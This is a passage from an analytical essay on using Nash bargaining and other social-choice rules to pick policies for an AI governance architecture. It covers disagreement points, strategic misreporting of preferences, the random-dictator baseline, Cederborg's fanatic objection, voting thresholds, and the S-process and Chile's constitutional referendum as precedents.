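For example, a company will make £10 million if it builds a plant in a town, and it offers the town a payment of £*t* million. The plant will also leave the town £10 million richer or poorer, with equal probability. If the town is indifferent to risk, these two possibilities cancel out and Nash's rule sets the payment at £5 million. But suppose the town counts every pound it loses as two. Its expected utility is then ½(*t* + 10) + ½ × 2(*t* − 10), or 1.5*t* − 5. Nash's rule now maximises (10 − *t*) × (1.5*t*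 − 5), which gives a payment of £6.67 million, so the town receives £1.67 million more because it is averse to losses.

Policies that reshape the world are probably more like the plant than like the computer time, so cautious stakeholders won't necessarily lose out under Nash's rule. Whether they do depends on how much of the risk falls on them.

### False reports and wrong estimates

The cautious laboratory could get 50 hours instead of 33.3 by falsely saying it is indifferent to risk. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that under Nash's rule this is the best strategy whatever the other party does. When both parties follow it in dividing a single good, they split it equally. The lie is hard to catch because others know that the laboratory prefers more hours to fewer, but not how strongly it would prefer a safe 40 to a gamble on 100. But Osborne found that in a simple model of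 negotiation, a party may want to seem more risk averse than it is.

Sam can gain by lying too. If he claims that A would leave him 5 units worse off than no deal, Nash's rule excludes A and selects B with certainty. His true expected utility rises from 3.75 to 5, and Priya's falls from 6 to 4. Under the utilitarian rule he would gain by exaggerating all his utilities, as in the tripling example, and under the egalitarian rule he would gain by understating them.

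A system that estimated utilities from interviews and behaviour would have the advantage of not having to take Sam's word for any of this. But a wrong estimate has the same effect on the bargain as a lie. If the model wrongly classes a bold laboratory as cautious, that laboratory loses 17 hours, as it would if its weight were halved. The laboratory might never find out, because its options would all be ranked correctly and the mistake would lie in a utility curve, which few people could check even for themselves. To catch such mistakes, the elicitors would have to ask people to choose between gambles as well as between policies.

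If simulated people vary less than real ones, as Park and colleagues found for survey answers, the estimates may also make everyone seem closer to average in caution. When stakeholders are dividing something certain, this would help the timid at the expense of the bold. When a policy might do serious harm, it would instead reduce the compensation timid stakeholders get for their caution.

Estimating preferences doesn't stop people from acting strategically, either. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, warns that people who label data for AI training may answer strategically if they think certain patterns of answers will benefit them. A government that knew how the elicitors worked could coach its negotiators or shape its public behaviour years in advance, while an ordinary citizen would just answer the questions. Crawford and Varian studied parties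 who distort their own preferences, but when preferences are estimated, whoever fits the model can also change the result, even if every stakeholder answers truthfully.

### Whether axioms can justify a division

A bargaining rule can be a prediction about what rational people will agree to, or a recommendation about what they should agree to. Kıbrıs compares the second kind of rule to an arbitrator and attributes the predictive interpretation to Nash. Nash's own wording could support either interpretation, since he wanted to determine how much satisfaction each person "should expect to get" but also called the results fair bargains.

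The prediction has some theoretical support. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation. Later economists reached it with a different model, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something and each rejection shrinks its value to a fraction δ of what it was. The proposer has to offer just enough that the responder gains nothing by waiting. A responder who rejects the offer proposes next and keeps a share *s*, which is worth δ*s* now. The first proposer therefore offers δ*s* and keeps *s* = 1 − δ*s*, which gives *s* = 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán calculates that the proposer keeps 67% at δ = 0.5 and 50.25% at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches Nash's.

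This suggests a case for using the solver as an arbitrator, because it could take the parties straight to the bargain that patient and equally skilled negotiators would have reached, without rewarding whoever made the first offer or had better lawyers.

The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that such a bargain may still be unjust. In his example of a labour market with high unemployment, workers who would starve without a job may accept dreadful wages. Nash's rule may predict those wages quite well, but this doesn't make them a good outcome. The symmetry axiom treats the employer and the workers alike in dividing the gains from a deal, but doesn't correct for the fact that only the workers face starvation without one.

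I think Sen is right, and his objection also applies to the other rules that start from the disagreement point. Dividing the gains equally between a starving worker and a rich employer still leaves the worker poor and the employer rich. The prediction can help explain why powerful parties would join and keep to a Nash bargain, but Sen's workers could accept that explanation and still deny that the bargain was fair to them.

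Another difficulty is what economists call welfarism. All four rules use only the utilities and the disagreement point, so two situations with the same numbers get the same answer. Priya and Sam might be two companies dividing a market, or Priya might own a dam and Sam a house in the valley that policy A would flood. The numbers (12, 0), (4, 5) and (0, 6) could fit either story, but most people would say that Sam's ownership of the house matters in the second. The OAA can deal with some such cases before the solver runs, by prohibiting policies that flood people's homes, but Sam's rights are then protected by the prohibition and not by the bargaining axioms.

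Axioms are still useful for exposing bad methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that uses them to find conditions under which ways of training AI on human judgements must go wrong. In bargaining, axioms have not settled which solution to use, and *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) says it is widely recognised that no single approach is correct. Public opinion does not clearly favour Nash's rule either. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) observes that Nash's rule tends to respond more strongly than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to one side's bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

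### Nash bargaining in recent AI research

Researchers have nevertheless used Nash's rule in several areas of AI, often for problems where nobody's consent is at issue. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a method that trains a language model on several objectives at once and treats the objectives as the bargainers. It sets each objective's weight so that the weight times the objective's improvement is about 1, so an objective that is improving quickly gets less weight.

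The same relationship holds for Priya and Sam. At Nash's solution they expect 6 and 3.75, so their weights are 1/6 and 1/3.75. With these weights, A scores 12/6 = 2, B scores 4/6 + 5/3.75 = 2, and C scores only 1.6. Because A and B tie, the solver can mix them. The OAA's training step needs several weightings because any one of them yields a single policy, such as A or B, and the solver may have to combine the two.

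Garrido-Merchán argues, about reinforcement learning in general, that choosing among these rules means choosing an axiom, not an optimiser. A better training algorithm will reach the chosen target faster, but using one is no evidence that the target was right.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) warns that AI systems trained on records of human negotiations learn to reproduce power imbalances and habits such as fixating on the opening offer. It uses Nash's solution as the target instead. This would remove the effect of a clever opening offer, but any imbalance in what the parties can do without a deal would still affect the result, because the formula takes those alternatives as inputs.

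The most ambitious proposal is in Tyler John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025). John argues that people who want the long-term future to go well should aim for a very advanced AI system that takes account of everyone's values, not just their own. He favours something like Nash bargaining with equal weights. One of his reasons is that a single moral theory that controls everything might be wrong and destroy most of what matters, whereas a compromise keeps a place for many theories.

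The example of Priya and Sam supports part of this. If they tossed a fair coin and let the winner choose any policy, the result would be A or C, with an expected payoff of 6 for Priya and 3 for Sam. Nash's lottery gives them 6 and 3.75, so Sam does better and Priya does no worse. Scale invariance also helps with the hedging, because a moral theory can't dominate the bargain just by assigning its concerns a million times more importance than anyone else's. However, the theory also gets no extra influence if its concerns really are that important.

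Small minorities may get less than people would expect from the word "democracy". Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to spread nature to other planets: 49 want to spread it, one cares only about preventing the suffering of wild animals, and 50 don't mind either way. Spreading ordinary nature is worth 10 to each of the 49 and 0 to the objector. Spreading plants but no sentient animals is worth 9 to each of the 49 and 6 to the objector. If lotteries are allowed, Nash's rule gives this compromise only a 20% chance, because the small loss to each enthusiast counts 49 times. The objector's expected value is then 1.2 out of a possible 6. The compromise is certain to be chosen only if each enthusiast loses no more than 0.2 from it. The rule does give the minority something that a majority vote would not, but how much depends on how much the majority loses by accommodating it.

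### Choosing the rule

If no set of axioms settles the matter, the stakeholders have to choose a rule themselves, and they could need another rule to make that choice. Kıbrıs describes a procedure, proposed by Eric van Damme in 1986, that might avoid this problem. Each of two parties names a bargaining rule. If the rules give different outcomes, neither party may receive more than their own rule would have given them, and the parties apply both rules again to the options that remain. They repeat this until the outcomes converge. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's rule.

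This elegant argument for Nash's rule depends on the parties accepting van Damme's way of resolving their disagreement, and a different procedure could favour a different rule. It also concerns what parties would do to get as much as possible for themselves, so it doesn't answer Sen.

A simpler safeguard is to fix the rule at the agenda-setting stage, before the search has produced any policies. Priya would find it harder to hold out for the utilitarian rule if she didn't yet know that a policy worth 12 to her existed. She would have to consider how each rule might treat her if she ended up in Sam's position. Powerful stakeholders could still guess roughly where they would stand, so this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

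## What counts as no deal

Nash's rule gives policy A a 25% chance when Priya and Sam would each get nothing without a deal. If only their fallbacks change, the same three policies, worth (12, 0), (4, 5) and (0, 6), lead to very different bargains:

| No deal is worth | Chance of A | Priya expects | Sam expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25% | 6 | 3.75 |
| (4, 0) | 50% | 8 | 2.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0% | 4 | 5 |

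In the second row, Priya can get 4 on her own, so her gain is 8*p* instead of 4 + 8*p*, and the product 8*p* × (5 − 5*p*) is largest at *p* = 1/2. In the third row, Sam gains only 2 even from B, so any chance of A would take a large part of his gain, and the rule picks B with certainty.

davidad's 2022 post leaves the disagreement point open, and the candidates for it favour different people.

### A forecast of the status quo

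The obvious choice for the no-deal outcome is the future the world is heading for anyway. The OAA's review step already requires a report on this future, which davidad calls "the status-quo trajectory of the world". Measuring gains from that baseline favours people whose lives are going well because, unlike Sen's workers, they would still do well if they refused a deal.

Dalrymple uses "status quo" in another sense in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). There it means the course of events "in which no powerful AI systems take any actions", and he proposes penalising plans that move the world away from it. This definition makes sense for discouraging side effects, but if somebody is about to build a dangerous AI, it leaves out that AI, which a forecast of the real world would include.

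The difference matters because a risk of catastrophe affects how the parties divide the gains, as well as how many policies count as an improvement. Suppose Priya and Sam each rate ordinary life without a deal at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000:

| Forecast risk of catastrophe | No deal is worth | Chance of A | Priya expects | Sam expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0, 0) | 25% | 6 | 3.75 |
| 1% | (−10, −10) | 62.5% | 9 | 1.88 |
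| 2% | (−20, −20) | 100% | 12 | 0 |
| 10% | (−100, −100) | 100% | 12 | 0 |

Nash's rule compares proportional changes in the gains. When no deal is worth −100, B gives Priya a gain of 104 and Sam a gain of 105. Moving from B to A adds 8 to her gain and takes 5 from his. Her gain rises by a larger proportion than his falls, so A ranks higher under the rule, although it gives Sam nothing beyond avoiding the catastrophe.

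If Sam rated the catastrophe at −500 instead, a 10% risk would put the disagreement point at (−100, −50), and the rule would choose B with certainty. So Sam does worse in the bargain if the catastrophe would be worse for him.

Like worst-case scores, a bleak forecast can make almost any policy look like a gain. This may be correct if the risk is real. But the forecast comes from the same world model that the solver uses to score policies, and raising the risk from zero to 2% takes everything from Sam without changing any of the available policies. The modellers therefore need to justify their forecast to Sam as carefully as they justify their predictions about A and B.

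### A race, a world without AI, or a guaranteed minimum

The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point in standard bargaining theory as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement. An unconstrained AI race fits this description well.

Suppose a leading company, its rival and the general public are dividing 100 units of benefit from a powerful AI. Without a deal, the companies race. The leading company has a 50% chance of winning everything, the rival has a 20% chance, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe, which for simplicity counts as zero for everyone. The expected benefits without a deal are therefore 50, 20 and 0. Nash's rule divides the remaining 30 equally, which gives the company 60, the rival 30 and the public 10. The public gets the least because it has no chance of winning the race.

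If no deal instead means that nobody builds the AI, all three fallbacks are zero and each party gets 33.3. The public does much better, but the company would rather race because it expects to get 50 that way. A disagreement point can describe either what the parties would actually do without a deal or what they should be entitled to start from.

A world without AI is not a neutral baseline either, because a person with a currently incurable disease that an AI could treat would negotiate from a worse position than a healthy person.

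Bargaining could also start from a guaranteed minimum, such as the resources davidad wants everyone to have to maintain at least their previous standard of living. This would favour people who have little now. But the minimum has much less effect if it only limits which policies are acceptable than if the solver measures gains from it. Suppose Sam's minimum is worth 3 to him, and both fallbacks are otherwise zero. If the solver only requires Sam's expected utility to reach 3, the outcome doesn't change, because Nash's original lottery already gives him 3.75. If it measures his gain from 3, it chooses B and he gets 5.

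A developer of a "moral parliament", a tool in which representatives of different moral views bargain over how to spend a budget, ran into the same problem. In a discussion of Tyler John's deep democracy proposal, the developer reported that results from Nash's rule were very sensitive to the default, and that anyone who was happy with the default got disproportionate bargaining power. The team first assumed that without a deal, each representative would spend its own share of the budget. Bargains were then rare, because each representative usually had an option that suited it well and preferred spending its own share to any compromise. Setting the default to a neutral zero produced compromises, but many of the representatives would have preferred to spend their own shares.

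The developer also gave an example with two moral views, one concerned with suffering everywhere and one concerned only with its holders' own community. Measured from the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. B wins, because 4 × 6 is greater than 2 × 10. Measured from the worst possible world, A is worth 10,002 and 12, and B is worth 10,004 and 8. A now wins easily. The worst world is far worse by the first view's standards, so the 2-point advantage that view gives B barely changes the product.

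This is one developer's impression, and the team never published a separate study of defaults. But it is informative because the problem appeared in a working tool, where nobody was trying to construct a difficult case. John agreed that defaults are a problem and expected that somebody, or some desirable property of the bargain, would have to be sacrificed.

### Fallbacks that the parties can change

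So far each party's fallback has been fixed, but negotiators can often change one another's. They usually call a fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *BATNAs in negotiation* criticises the common description of a BATNA as an outside option independent of the other side, because in many relationships each side's alternative depends on what the other does.

Nash extended his bargaining theory to threats in 1953. In this version, each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the outcome of carrying out those threats becomes the disagreement point for the bargaining that follows. A threat can therefore change the agreement even if nobody carries it out.

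Suppose no deal is worth 0 to both Priya and Sam, but Priya commits to an action that would leave her worse off by 1 and Sam by 2 if they fail to agree. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −2), and the chance of A rises from 25% to 39%. Her commitment raises her expected payoff from 6 to 7.1 and lowers Sam's from 3.75 to 3.06.

Sam might not believe Priya's threat, because carrying it out would hurt her. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extended the reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting. Governments and AI companies have this kind of long relationship, so a government that threatens to cut off a rival's computer chips has reasons to follow through.

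### Whether threats should count

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave the best-known example of the moral problem in a lecture published in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. They are neighbors with thin walls and the same free hour every evening. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. But Matthew would rather they both play than neither, while Luke would rather neither play than both. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should get more than half of the evenings.

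A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Playing alone is worth 10 to either musician, and keeping quiet while the other plays is worth 4. If both play, the result is worth 2 to Matthew and 0 to Luke. If neither plays, it is worth 0 to Matthew and 2 to Luke. Each musician's strongest threat is to play every evening, so no deal means both play. Nash's rule then lets Matthew play alone two evenings out of three. If no deal meant silence, Luke would get two out of three.

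John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, and Rawls denied that a division according to "threat advantage" is just. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a drummer who didn't care whether his neighbour played could play as often as he liked. Rawls thought the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point and that bargaining theory could not supply one.

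The economist James Buchanan accepted the results of conflict as a starting point for agreement. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined people without laws, who each divide their effort between producing goods, taking other people's and defending their own. Eventually nobody can gain by changing this division, and Buchanan called the result the "natural distribution". Everyone can then gain by agreeing to disarm, because they no longer have to put effort into fighting. But the strong keep their advantage, and Buchanan accepted that the agreement might even resemble slavery. The fallback in an AI race is similar, because it gives each party what it could expect to win.

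David Gauthier rejected this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Under his rule, people may not bring to the bargain any gains they made by leaving someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. The slaves would gain from accepting, but once the masters had given up the means of force, the freed slaves would have no reason to keep serving them.

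Gauthier's rule would exclude Priya's threat, because Sam would lose nothing if she weren't there. The rule is harder to apply to a company whose experiments endanger everybody. The company might earn the same profits if nobody else were at risk, in which case those profits don't come from the danger it causes. But it does profit from that danger if it demands a larger share of the bargain in return for stopping, and a disagreement point based on the race gives it the larger share automatically.

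Buchanan's approach gives the strong a reason to sign, and Gauthier's gives the weak a reason to keep their side of the bargain. A system that enforces the agreement could make the weak's reason less important in practice, since it would not need everyone's willing cooperation. However, enforcement doesn't answer Rawls, because a stakeholder has the same complaint about an unfair agreement even if they cannot resist it.

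### Boundaries as a starting point

Critch (2022) suggested in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the boundaries between parties could determine the disagreement point. He means a boundary to be a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a firewall or a national border. Someone who leaves a negotiation can go home, but home is a dependable fallback only if something stops the other party from attacking it.

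To find the fallback, Critch would first ask whether an existing physical boundary is strong enough to protect each party. If not, he would ask whether a social convention protects them. If no convention does, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing which position each would occupy. This last question also relies on hypothetical agreement. Critch presents these as research ideas, not a finished theory.

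This approach would exclude threats to invade, injure or hack another party if the talks fail. However, Vladimir Nesov suggested in a comment on Critch's post that when a bargain would violate the parties' boundaries, they may escalate towards conflict and then bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails too, they can escalate further. There could then be several disagreement points, and a party that is better at conflict might prefer to negotiate from a later one.

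Work by Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries was a large part of why davidad thought he could write a short list of safety conditions. The boundaries in those conditions could also define the disagreement point as how well each party would do if everyone else left it alone.

However, each party's starting position depends heavily on which boundaries count. If only people's skins count, a landowner and a tenant have the same protection, but if fences also count, the landowner starts the bargain with the land. Similarly, if national borders count, each country starts with the natural resources inside its borders.

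In comments on the idea of boundaries, davidad explained that a boundary belongs to a simplified model of cause and effect, in which information reaches a person through the senses. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that model less accurate, so ordinary speech does not pierce it, but a sound that causes damage does.

By this test, Matthew's trumpet probably doesn't pierce Luke's boundary, so the fallback is still noise and Matthew gets two evenings out of three. If the boundary is instead the wall of Luke's home and no noise may cross it, the fallback is silence and Luke gets two out of three. Both answers respect a boundary, so choosing between them requires a view about whether people have a right to quiet.

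davidad also noted that if somebody is already effectively imprisoned, pouring more concrete around them would not make the model any less accurate. A fallback based on such boundaries would therefore treat existing confinement as normal. Failing to help someone doesn't pierce their boundary either, which is why he would add a few positive goals such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. If the solver used boundaries as the disagreement point, it would need similar additions, or a person without water would start the bargain facing death from thirst.

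### Choosing a dictator at random

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) calls for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy", which makes that policy the disagreement point. The policy usually means choosing one person at random and doing whatever they want. Its appeal is that everyone has the same chance of being chosen, however rich or powerful they are.

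For Priya and Sam, this is the coin toss between A and C, so the disagreement point is (6, 3). Nash's rule then gives A a 32.5% chance. Priya expects 6.6 and Sam expects 3.38, so both do better than with the toss.

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give a powerful AI, objected that a random dictator might use the AI to torture people. He had already made this argument against a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for billions of people negotiate as though a random vote will decide the outcome. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines a few fanatics who want the AI to punish all heretics as much as possible.

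Suppose one of 100 people is a fanatic and each of the others rates the maximum punishment at −10,000. Choosing a dictator at random exposes them to a 1% chance of it, which is worth −100. So they would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −50 if that persuaded the fanatic to give up his chance of imposing the maximum. The worse the punishment he would impose as dictator, the more he can demand. Arbital, the reference site that had described this version of the proposal, later added a note about Cederborg's argument.

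Dalrymple replied that under the policy he intended, the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics is not one of these, because it leaves the heretics worse off.

His answer combines two baselines. The world without superintelligence determines which policies are acceptable, and the random dictator determines the point from which the solver measures gains. Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth (0, 3) to Priya and Sam. If Priya is dictator, the best she can do while leaving Sam with 3 is a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, worth (7.2, 3). If Sam is dictator, he still chooses C, worth (0, 6). The average of the two is (3.6, 4.5), and with gains measured from that point, Nash's rule gives A only a 2.5% chance. Besides protecting Sam from torture, the clarification raises his expected payoff from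 3.38 to 4.88.

### When no policy benefits everyone

Cederborg accepted that this was an important difference, but argued that there might now be no acceptable policy. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the world's future. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, would rather have no AI than be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than with no AI, and if it doesn't, Bob is. So no policy for a powerful AI can be a Pareto improvement over having no AI, however much it benefits everyone else.

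In another version, Gregg and Jeff both object to anything that improves a heretic's life, but they define heresy differently. Everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so together they block any improvement to anyone's life. Cederborg concedes that such people may be rare, but two are enough to block every improvement, and the stakeholders could include billions of people.

In a later discussion, a commenter replied to Cederborg that people who dislike each other still trade. In the commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic have a machine that can make 20 cakes. The fanatic values each cake he receives at +1 and each cake a heretic receives at −1. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, his total is 11 − 9 = 2, and everyone gains. A Pareto improvement exists as long as the benefits are large enough to make up for the spite.

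This works for people who would accept something in exchange. Cederborg's Bob wouldn't, because he objects to who controls the future, and no number of cakes changes that. A deal with him fails if he rates the best available policy below no AI, even if his preferences aren't infinitely strong.

The commenter then suggested that Bob might change his mind if he knew more and reflected longer. Some fanatics probably would, but Cederborg replied that new facts need not change a person's basic values, and that the argument still works if one person like Bob remains. A reflection process designed to remove Bob's views would solve the problem by changing Bob himself.

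Another suggestion was that the first system could create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to, or many human-level AIs that improve the world without controlling its future. Cederborg answered that Bob would blame the first system, since creating a successor that can't punish is morally the same as refusing to punish.

They also discussed a baseline in which no deal means that the AI exists but does nothing. Bob can then no longer object that a deal brings an unethical AI into the world. Cederborg then imagined a second Bob, who doesn't regard a completely inactive AI as a ruler and objects only once it acts. The commenter found him much less convincing than the first Bob and no longer considered this the biggest problem with the proposal.

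Even if we ignore preferences for other people's suffering, there may be no acceptable policy. Cederborg gives an example without malice, in which two followers of ancient Egyptian religion want an AI to restore a temple. Builders had used the stones of an older temple for a newer one, which was later destroyed too. One man thinks the AI must rebuild the older temple, and the other thinks it must use the same stones to rebuild the newer one. If each would reject any AI that makes what he considers the wrong choice, there is again no policy acceptable to both.

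Cederborg's argument holds if such people exist and the solver gives each of them a floor based on their own preferences. It is weaker for a short list of stakeholders who are willing to compromise, and the OAA's limited task might give the parties fewer such things to disagree about. But people who don't share Bob's beliefs could claim to, because a preference that its holder won't trade for anything works as a veto. An elicitor would struggle to tell a sincere Bob from a company that says it could never accept limits on its research.

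Cederborg's remedy is to give people more influence over preferences about them. A preference about Dave would count only if it expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. This would exclude Bob's demand that the AI punish Dave. It would not settle the temple dispute, because neither man's demand there is about another person.

Dalrymple's 2023 wording is also somewhat flexible. He wrote that people should propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", judged both by citizens' own preferences and by a more impersonal standard of well-being. Bob loses nothing by the second standard when Dave escapes punishment, so the solver could allow the policy. That seems right, but Bob would still be worse off by his own preferences, and the operators could not honestly tell him that he had gained from the bargain.

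## The stakeholders' vote and the power to stop

In the OAA, the solver's chosen bargain is only a proposal until the stakeholders have read the reports and voted on it. Someone like Bob, who has seen the solver record a gain that he denies, can vote against it. Whether his vote stops the bargain depends on the voting rule, which in davidad's outline is a weighted majority unless that majority prefers another procedure.

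### What the votes reveal

If the solver has respected everyone's disagreement point and its estimates are right, each stakeholder expects to gain from the policy. Stakeholders who voted only on that basis would all vote yes, so each vote against is a sign that something may be wrong. Suppose the solver assumed that Leila would accept a week without power if she thought about it long enough. She reads the report, thinks about it and votes no. The elicitors may have misjudged her, or she may not believe the forecast. She may be holding out for a better bargain, or object to the division even though it benefits her.

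The operators could find out which by asking her, then correct the estimate and run the solver again. Under majority rule they don't need to, because the policy passes without her vote. A trial vote before the binding one would let them use this information.

A vote in favour reveals less. When Priya and Sam faced a 2% risk of catastrophe, Nash's rule selected policy A, which gave Sam 0. He would vote for A because 0 is better than the −20 he expected without a deal, but he would vote for B or C for the same reason. His vote would show that he prefers A to no deal, but not whether he thinks the division is fair. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this problem in 1978. An official who can put a single budget to the voters can get a larger one approved if the budget that follows a rejection is worse for them. A ballot that listed A, B and no deal would at least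 let Sam record that he prefers B.

### The S-process

The S-process, Dalrymple's rough model for the bargaining mechanism, also leaves the last decision to people. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to recommend grants to charities. Funders agree on a group of recommenders, who read the applications and work with the funders on a simulation app (the "S" stands for "simulation") over several meetings, but the funders "always have final say".

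The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders and one funder, Tallinn. For each application, every recommender entered a marginal utility function for how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. They revised these functions as they talked to one another. Tallinn entered his own functions for how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. The software simulated many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn made some final adjustments. The recommendations totaled $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the Fund had estimated.

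This procedure does not guarantee anyone a minimum outcome. The Fund designed it to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so recommenders cannot block a grant they dislike. Three recommenders in the "Freedom" track supplied $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while those in the "Fairness" track supplied none. A recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio went ahead although at least two recommenders publicly disowned it.

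The S-process shows that software can combine experts' judgements in a form that a funder will act on. It is a weaker precedent for the review vote, because Tallinn is deciding what to do with his own money. He can change one grant without reopening the others, and he can make grants that the process did not endorse. If he regrets a decision, he can act differently in the next round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised one for 2026. OAA stakeholders would accept or reject a whole policy, possibly for decades, on behalf of people who, like the S-process's applicants, depend on the result but have no vote.

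### Chile's rejected constitution

In Chile, a large electorate voted on a text that its representatives had negotiated. OnCuba News' *Chile rechaza propuesta de nueva Constitución con el 61,86% de los votos* (2022) reports that in 2020, almost 80% of voters supported writing a new constitution. Voters then elected a convention, which spent a year drafting 388 articles. Each article needed the support of two-thirds of the convention's members.

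The country voted on the text on 4 September 2022. Bravo (2022), in *Plebiscito 2022*, gives the electoral service's count:

| | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 7,882,958 | 61.86% of valid votes |
| Approve | 4,860,093 | 38.14% of valid votes |
| Everyone who voted | 13,021,063 | 86% of registered voters |

About 52% of all registered voters rejected the text, so low turnout cannot explain the result. "Reject" won in all 16 of the country's regions, according to Diario La Voz's *En 16 regiones de Chile se impuso la opción del rechazo* (2022).

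A text that had met a two-thirds threshold among elected negotiators won less than two-fifths of the public vote. One reason to expect a gap is that voting for the convention was voluntary, and fewer than half of those eligible took part, whereas voting on the text was compulsory. The OAA could have the same problem if human representatives negotiate the agenda and the desiderata. Their approval would be poor evidence of what everyone else would approve, even if the public had chosen them.

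The vote also stopped the text, which no estimate could have done. But voters answered a single yes-or-no question about 388 articles, so the drafters could not tell from the result which articles had lost them the vote. Voters rejected a second text, from a differently elected body, in December 2023.

Chileans could reject the draft constitution fairly safely. The existing one stayed in force, and the next day Diario La Voz reported that left and right agreed the process should continue. Stakeholders in the OAA might believe that no deal means a dangerous race with no time for a second draft. That would give them a strong reason to approve a text they would otherwise reject.

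### Majority rule or near-unanimity

Suppose ten stakeholders have equal weight. Six expect to gain 1 each from a policy, and four expect to lose 5 each. A majority approves it, although the expected losses add up to 20 and the gains to 6. The solver's floors should have excluded such a policy, but they rest on the solver's estimates, which the four voters don't accept. Majority rule doesn't protect a minority that expects to lose. With unequal weights, the losing side could even include a large majority of the people affected.

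The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a stricter test for public spending in 1896. He argued that if a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost must leave everyone better off. Its supporters should therefore look for that division and win nearly unanimous approval. If they cannot find one, the project probably isn't worth the money. Wicksell did not require complete unanimity because one obstinate person could then block anything. He also recognised that a fair tax presupposes a fair distribution of property, so his test raises the same difficulties as choosing a disagreement point.

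Wicksell's demand is more realistic in the OAA than in a parliament. His legislators would have had to search for acceptable divisions by hand, whereas the OAA has a program that searches through policies to find them.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the costs of the demand in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A person choosing a voting rule faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions may impose on her. They fall as the required share of votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity, when she can veto anything that hurts her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the required share. She should prefer the rule with the lowest total. The following numbers are invented:

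| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if delay costs twice as much | Total if losses are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 30 | 6 | 36 | **42** | 66 |
| 75% | 18 | 14 | **32** | 46 | 50 |
| 90% | 8 | 26 | 34 | 60 | **42** |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

In this analysis, simple majority is the best rule only when delay is very harmful. Both changes in the last columns apply to the OAA, since a rival might build a dangerous AI while the stakeholders argue, and a bad policy could do lasting harm.

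Reaching a decision gets much harder as the required share of votes nears unanimity, because voters can hold out for a larger share of the gains. If a bargain needs all ten votes and would produce a total gain of 30, each voter can refuse to agree unless they get most of it. Voters can also block a policy by mistake. If 100 stakeholders each have an independent 5% chance of voting no through a misunderstanding, a policy that benefits all of them has only a 0.6% chance of unanimous approval, compared with a 99% chance of passing under a 90% rule.

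A veto also protects the status quo, which may be harming people. A company that expects to win an AI race could use its veto to keep the race going, and the public would bear the risk. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs come from what a group does, but in the acute risk period, failing to act could do more harm.

A high threshold below unanimity, around the 75% or 90% rows, seems the most defensible rule for deployment. It lets a substantial minority insist on better terms without giving every Bob a veto. davidad's wording permits such a rule if a weighted majority prefers it, but a majority that can adopt a strict rule may also be able to drop it when it blocks something the majority wants. Buchanan and Tullock wanted people to choose the voting rule unanimously, before they knew which side of later decisions they would be on. The stakeholders could come close to this by fixing the threshold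 at the agenda-setting stage, along with the bargaining rule.

### Ending a policy

The stakeholders approve a policy for a limited time. davidad would set the limit by balancing the harm of locking in one arrangement against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. Kolly and Segerie write that the desiderata only have to keep people safe for a few weeks until a better solution arrives, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

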